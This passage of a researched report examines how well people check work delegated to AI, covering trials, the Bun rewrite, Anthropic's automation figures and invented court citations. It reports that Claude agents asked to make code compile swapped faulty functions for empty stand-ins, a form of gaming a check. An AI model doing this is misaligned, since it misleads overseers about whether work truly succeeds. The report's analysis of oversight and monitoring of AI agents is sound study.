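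Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers' initial agreement was an estimated 53%. Some had different views about which techniques would work, and others had misread a proposal. After they discussed their scores in pairs and revised them, agreement on the judgements they felt strongly about rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points.

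On these pairs, they estimate that another researcher's scores would match the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. The test has too few pairs to rank the models reliably.

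The models may be somewhat better at this than their scores suggest. Fable 5 was right 69% of the time on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how closely each one addressed it. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

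The labels are also opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones produced useful results. A model that disagreed with the researchers might therefore sometimes have been right. Even so, these results give a firm no evidence that an AI would choose between its analysts' ideas as an expert would. Relying on human experts also calls for caution, because they reached 77% agreement with each other only after discussion, and only on the clearest cases.

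### Whether delegation erodes the skill of checking

The most experienced radiologists caught the most errors, and they had gained their experience by reading scans themselves. If people stop doing the work that AI can do, they may lose, or never gain, the ability to check it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the second possibility with 52 programmers who had to use an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). Half could ask a GPT-4o assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

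The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. They were not significantly faster on average, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. All of them finished both tasks, while four people in the other group did not. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, the skill most useful for checking an AI's code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

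How people used the AI seemed to matter. The four who had it write the code were fastest, at 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two others had the AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious or capable programmers may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

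Replies to the paper have mostly been about how much it proves. According to Engineer's Codex, a newsletter for programmers, the finding is important, but the study's design limits what can be concluded from it. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions whether it proves, as some readers believe, that AI makes people slower and dumber. The programmers took the quiz right after about half an hour of work, so it can't show what they would know after using the library for a year. It also tested whether they learned something new, not whether they lost a skill they already had.

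In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied whether 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics became less skilled at colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, after the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

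AI may not have caused this drop of a fifth in three months. The study did not assign patients at random to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer growths. Critics also noted that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The size of the drop is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The result is worrying enough to justify a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence of how much skill people lose.

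Any such loss of skill would make the worker catch fewer of the AI's errors and be worse at redoing the task. In the example from Huang and colleagues, catching half of the AI's errors raised the success rate from 75% to 78%. If years of delegation reduced the worker's own accuracy to 65% and the catch rate to 30%, the success rate would fall to 72%, below the 75% achieved before the firm began to delegate. But if the AI's accuracy improved from 65% to 80% over the same years, the success rate would rise to 84% despite the worker's loss of skill.

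The firm would then depend on an AI that its staff were less able to check. It could limit this loss of skill by having analysts do a randomly chosen tenth of the work without AI, which would also give it an up-to-date estimate of the analysts' error rate.

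## Field trials and records of work delegated to AI

People may check AI work differently in an experiment than they do in their jobs. Field trials reduce this problem by giving some people AI for their real work, or for similar tasks, and comparing them with people who don't have it. Companies' records of finished projects cover real work, but usually include no comparison with the same work done without AI.

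### Consultants, radiologists and law students

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran one of the first large trials, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks about developing and selling a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster and gave answers that graders rated about 40% better.

Another task looked similar, but the consultants did worse with GPT-4. They had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with staff. The spreadsheet was misleading without a detail from the interviews. About 84% of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had a short training session on using it. A current model would probably find the detail. But the consultants could not have known in advance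 that GPT-4 would help them on the shoe task and make them less accurate on the brand task, and firms still face that problem with newer models.

Medical researchers have run much larger trials. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a trial with more than 100,000 women, an image-recognition program scored the scans of half the women, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. This reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. In 2026 Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported how many women in each group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, which often means that the screening missed it. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with the program and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, but there was no sign that using the program led to more missed cancers.

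This is unusually good evidence about delegation because the researchers could count errors that nobody noticed at the time. Unlike a mistake in a market forecast, which may never be found, a missed tumour usually grows until a doctor finds it.

In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues reported a trial in which 127 law students did six tasks, such as drafting a memo. Both AI tools tested made the students faster and improved much of their work. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview, a general reasoning model, cited more invented material. The other tool reduced the need for checking by looking up sources in a legal database, and its users cited about as little invented material as students without AI.

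### Developers who thought they were faster

METR's 2025 trial involved 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

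METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), tasks took the original programmers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new programmers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

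METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because the trial missed the work that AI helped with most. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

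Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The average saving is 24%, but if the programmer keeps the last two tasks out of the trial, it will measure 10%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes METR's trial to try to correct for this. It estimates an average gain of about 6%, or 20% under deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and people.

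It also became harder to measure how long each task took, because many programmers now start an agent on one task and work on another while they wait. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed up programmers but that this kind of trial can no longer show by how much. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

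### Rewriting Bun

Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust automatically prevents many of the memory errors that made Bun crash. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Claude agents converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and the AI would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

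The agents' work went through several checks. Two other agents reviewed each change. They saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. The compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, then listed about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix. Finally, the agents had to get Bun's existing tests to pass, about 60,000 of them, containing more than a million separate checks. People had written the tests in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests worked on both the old and new versions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor in the project's success.

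The tests helped throughout the work, not only at the end. Each failure gave an agent something specific to fix, and Sumner could see progress as the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Tests also made one kind of cheating harder. When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. The code then compiled, but an empty function would fail any test that needed it to do something. Before accepting the new version, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any.

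The new version still introduced 19 known errors, or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. In one case, an agent left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently none of the tests did. The team has fixed all 19 errors, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

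Sumner discloses that Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in 2025, but outsiders can check some of the account. Sumner wrote that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, already ran on the new version, and Willison found evidence of this in an ordinary copy of Claude Code.

Nobody can check Sumner's estimate of the time saved in the same way, and METR's programmers misjudged their own speed badly. But even if the estimate is five times too high, three engineers would still have needed more than two months.

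In terms of the delegation rule, tests like Bun's raise the catch rate and make checking easier. People had spent years writing those tests, and the $165,000 doesn't include that work. The bicycle firm could use the same approach to replace an old stock-tracking spreadsheet, running five years of past orders through both versions and investigating every difference. It couldn't check a decision to enter a new country this way, because it has no old version to compare the decision with.

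### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic delegates more work to AI, and publishes more figures about it, than almost any other company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that some of the strongest engineers he has ever met now hand over almost all their coding to AI. The paper also reports that AI generates half of the new code at Google.

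The amount of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it helps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. METR's Thomas Kwa considers the case in which other work, such as choosing experiments, is a strict bottleneck. If programming had taken half of everyone's time, the amount of code could then at most double, however fast coding became. A much larger increase would mean that AI had sped up the other work too, or that much of the new code was code nobody would have bothered to write before.

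Anthropic also estimates how much of its research Claude leads, using a method described in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records and internal messages, then rated how much of each kind of task AI did, on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

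To produce these ratings, one Claude model studied how people and AI did each task and another chose the level, so both may have overrated AI's part in the work. The rise from 1% to 26% is more informative than either figure alone if the rating method stayed the same. Even accurate ratings would show only who did the work, not how good it was.

The same article reports that an automatic system blocked about one in 47,000 of the actions agents tried to take in August. Another system flags about 100,000 conversations a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, so we can learn little from these figures about how many ordinary mistakes get through. But they show that people can examine only a small share of the agents' work at this scale.

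From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up its research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

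AP (2026) reported the result as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is broader than METR's finding, because much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Still, METR saw that evidence and Anthropic couldn't change METR's main conclusions, so the assessment is better evidence than the company's own figures.

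### Reported gains and measured gains

Surveys are a cheap way to find out how many people use AI. For example, Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which 47% of developers said they used AI tools daily. People can answer such questions accurately, but it is harder for them to say how much AI has helped, because they have to imagine how a month of work would have gone without it.

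METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and managers between February and April. The median answer was that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The speed and value estimates can differ because people use AI for extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped. An analyst at the bicycle firm might make an interactive sales dashboard in an hour instead of two weeks, but the firm gains little if nobody needed the dashboard.

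Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's trial found that it slowed experienced programmers down. The trial studied different people and measured speed instead of value, so both results could be right. But METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

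Companies' internal surveys have similar problems. METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic's surveys about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents.

A larger poll about Claude Mythos Preview suggested a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research doubts this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that staff would need to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. If that guess is right, METR's later finding that the pace had doubled would make a large gain more believable, at least by October.

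Effects on profit are harder to find. In McKinsey's 2025 survey on the state of AI, 39% of respondents reported any effect of AI on their company's operating profit. AI may still have helped the other 61%. A company may gain too little to notice, spend the saved time on other work, or pass the savings on to customers because its competitors have the same tools. The figure is also based on managers' opinions, not calculated from company accounts. But if AI had made most employees' work 1.3 times as valuable by then, we would expect more companies to have noticed.

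### Invented citations in court

In 2023 two New York lawyers in a case against the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer that it was. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. By November 2025 it contained more than 500 cases, and he was adding a few per day, up from a few per month earlier that year. The database has grown since then. Many of the cases involved people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a case, but many others involved lawyers.

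Anyone with access to a legal database can catch one of these mistakes in a minute by looking up the citation. In several well-known cases, trained people were supposed to check the work and didn't.

| Document | Where checking failed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Brief against Avianca (2023) | A lawyer asked ChatGPT to confirm its own citation | Avianca's lawyers |
| Filings by the law firm Butler Snow in Alabama (2025) | A partner added citations without looking them up, and colleagues did not check them | Lawyers on the other side |
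| Rulings by two US federal judges (2025) | The courts issued drafts before the usual review | Lawyers in the cases |
| Deloitte's report to the Australian government (2025) | Neither Deloitte nor the department caught invented references before publication | A university researcher |

Deloitte refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000. The government said the report's recommendations had not changed, but a client who finds that some references don't exist has good reason to doubt the rest.

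Laboratory experiments show that people often accept wrong answers they could have caught, and these cases suggest that professional duty and the risk of public embarrassment don't reliably prevent this. The table also helps explain why such cases come to light. In court, the other side has a strong reason to look for mistakes and is paid to do it, while nobody outside the bicycle firm has a similar reason to read its market forecast.

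Even in court, some errors are much easier to notice than others. A quick search can expose an invented case, but to notice that a real case doesn't support the lawyer's argument, the reader has to understand both the case and the argument. Charlotin's database includes some errors of this second kind, but probably a smaller share of them than of invented cases.

### Errors that nobody counts

The database can't give an error rate because courts receive millions of filings a year, and nobody knows how often lawyers used AI to write them or how many contain unnoticed mistakes. The number of cases in the database could rise because lawyers are becoming more careless, more of them use AI, or judges have learned to look for these mistakes.

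A firm's own records can mislead it in the same way. Suppose the bicycle firm delegates 1,000 reports on import rules and 200 are wrong. Its staff catch 30% of the wrong reports, so 140 remain. If customs officials notice one in seven of those, the firm will hear about 20 and may conclude that its process fails 2% of the time, when the true figure is 14%. A competitor that checked nothing would use all 200 wrong reports and hear about 29, for an apparent failure rate of 2.9%. Its managers might reasonably but wrongly decide that checking was hardly worth the money.

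Companies also choose which projects to describe in public. Sumner didn't expect the Bun rewrite to work at first. If the agents had failed, Sumner might have deleted the code and gone back to fixing bugs, and few people would know how much the attempt had cost. For every company that announces a successful rewrite, several others may have quietly given up. The successes show that agents can do such work under good conditions, but not how often an attempt succeeds. Embarrassing failures also attract attention, so the public hears mostly about triumphs and scandals, and little about the ordinary reports in between.

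Chan and colleagues note that even in AI research there is little data on how often human reviewers miss AI's errors. They recommend that companies recheck past work for errors their reviewers missed, though they consider this one of their most laborious proposals. The Swedish mammogram trial did something similar, but it required more than 100,000 patients and years of follow-up.
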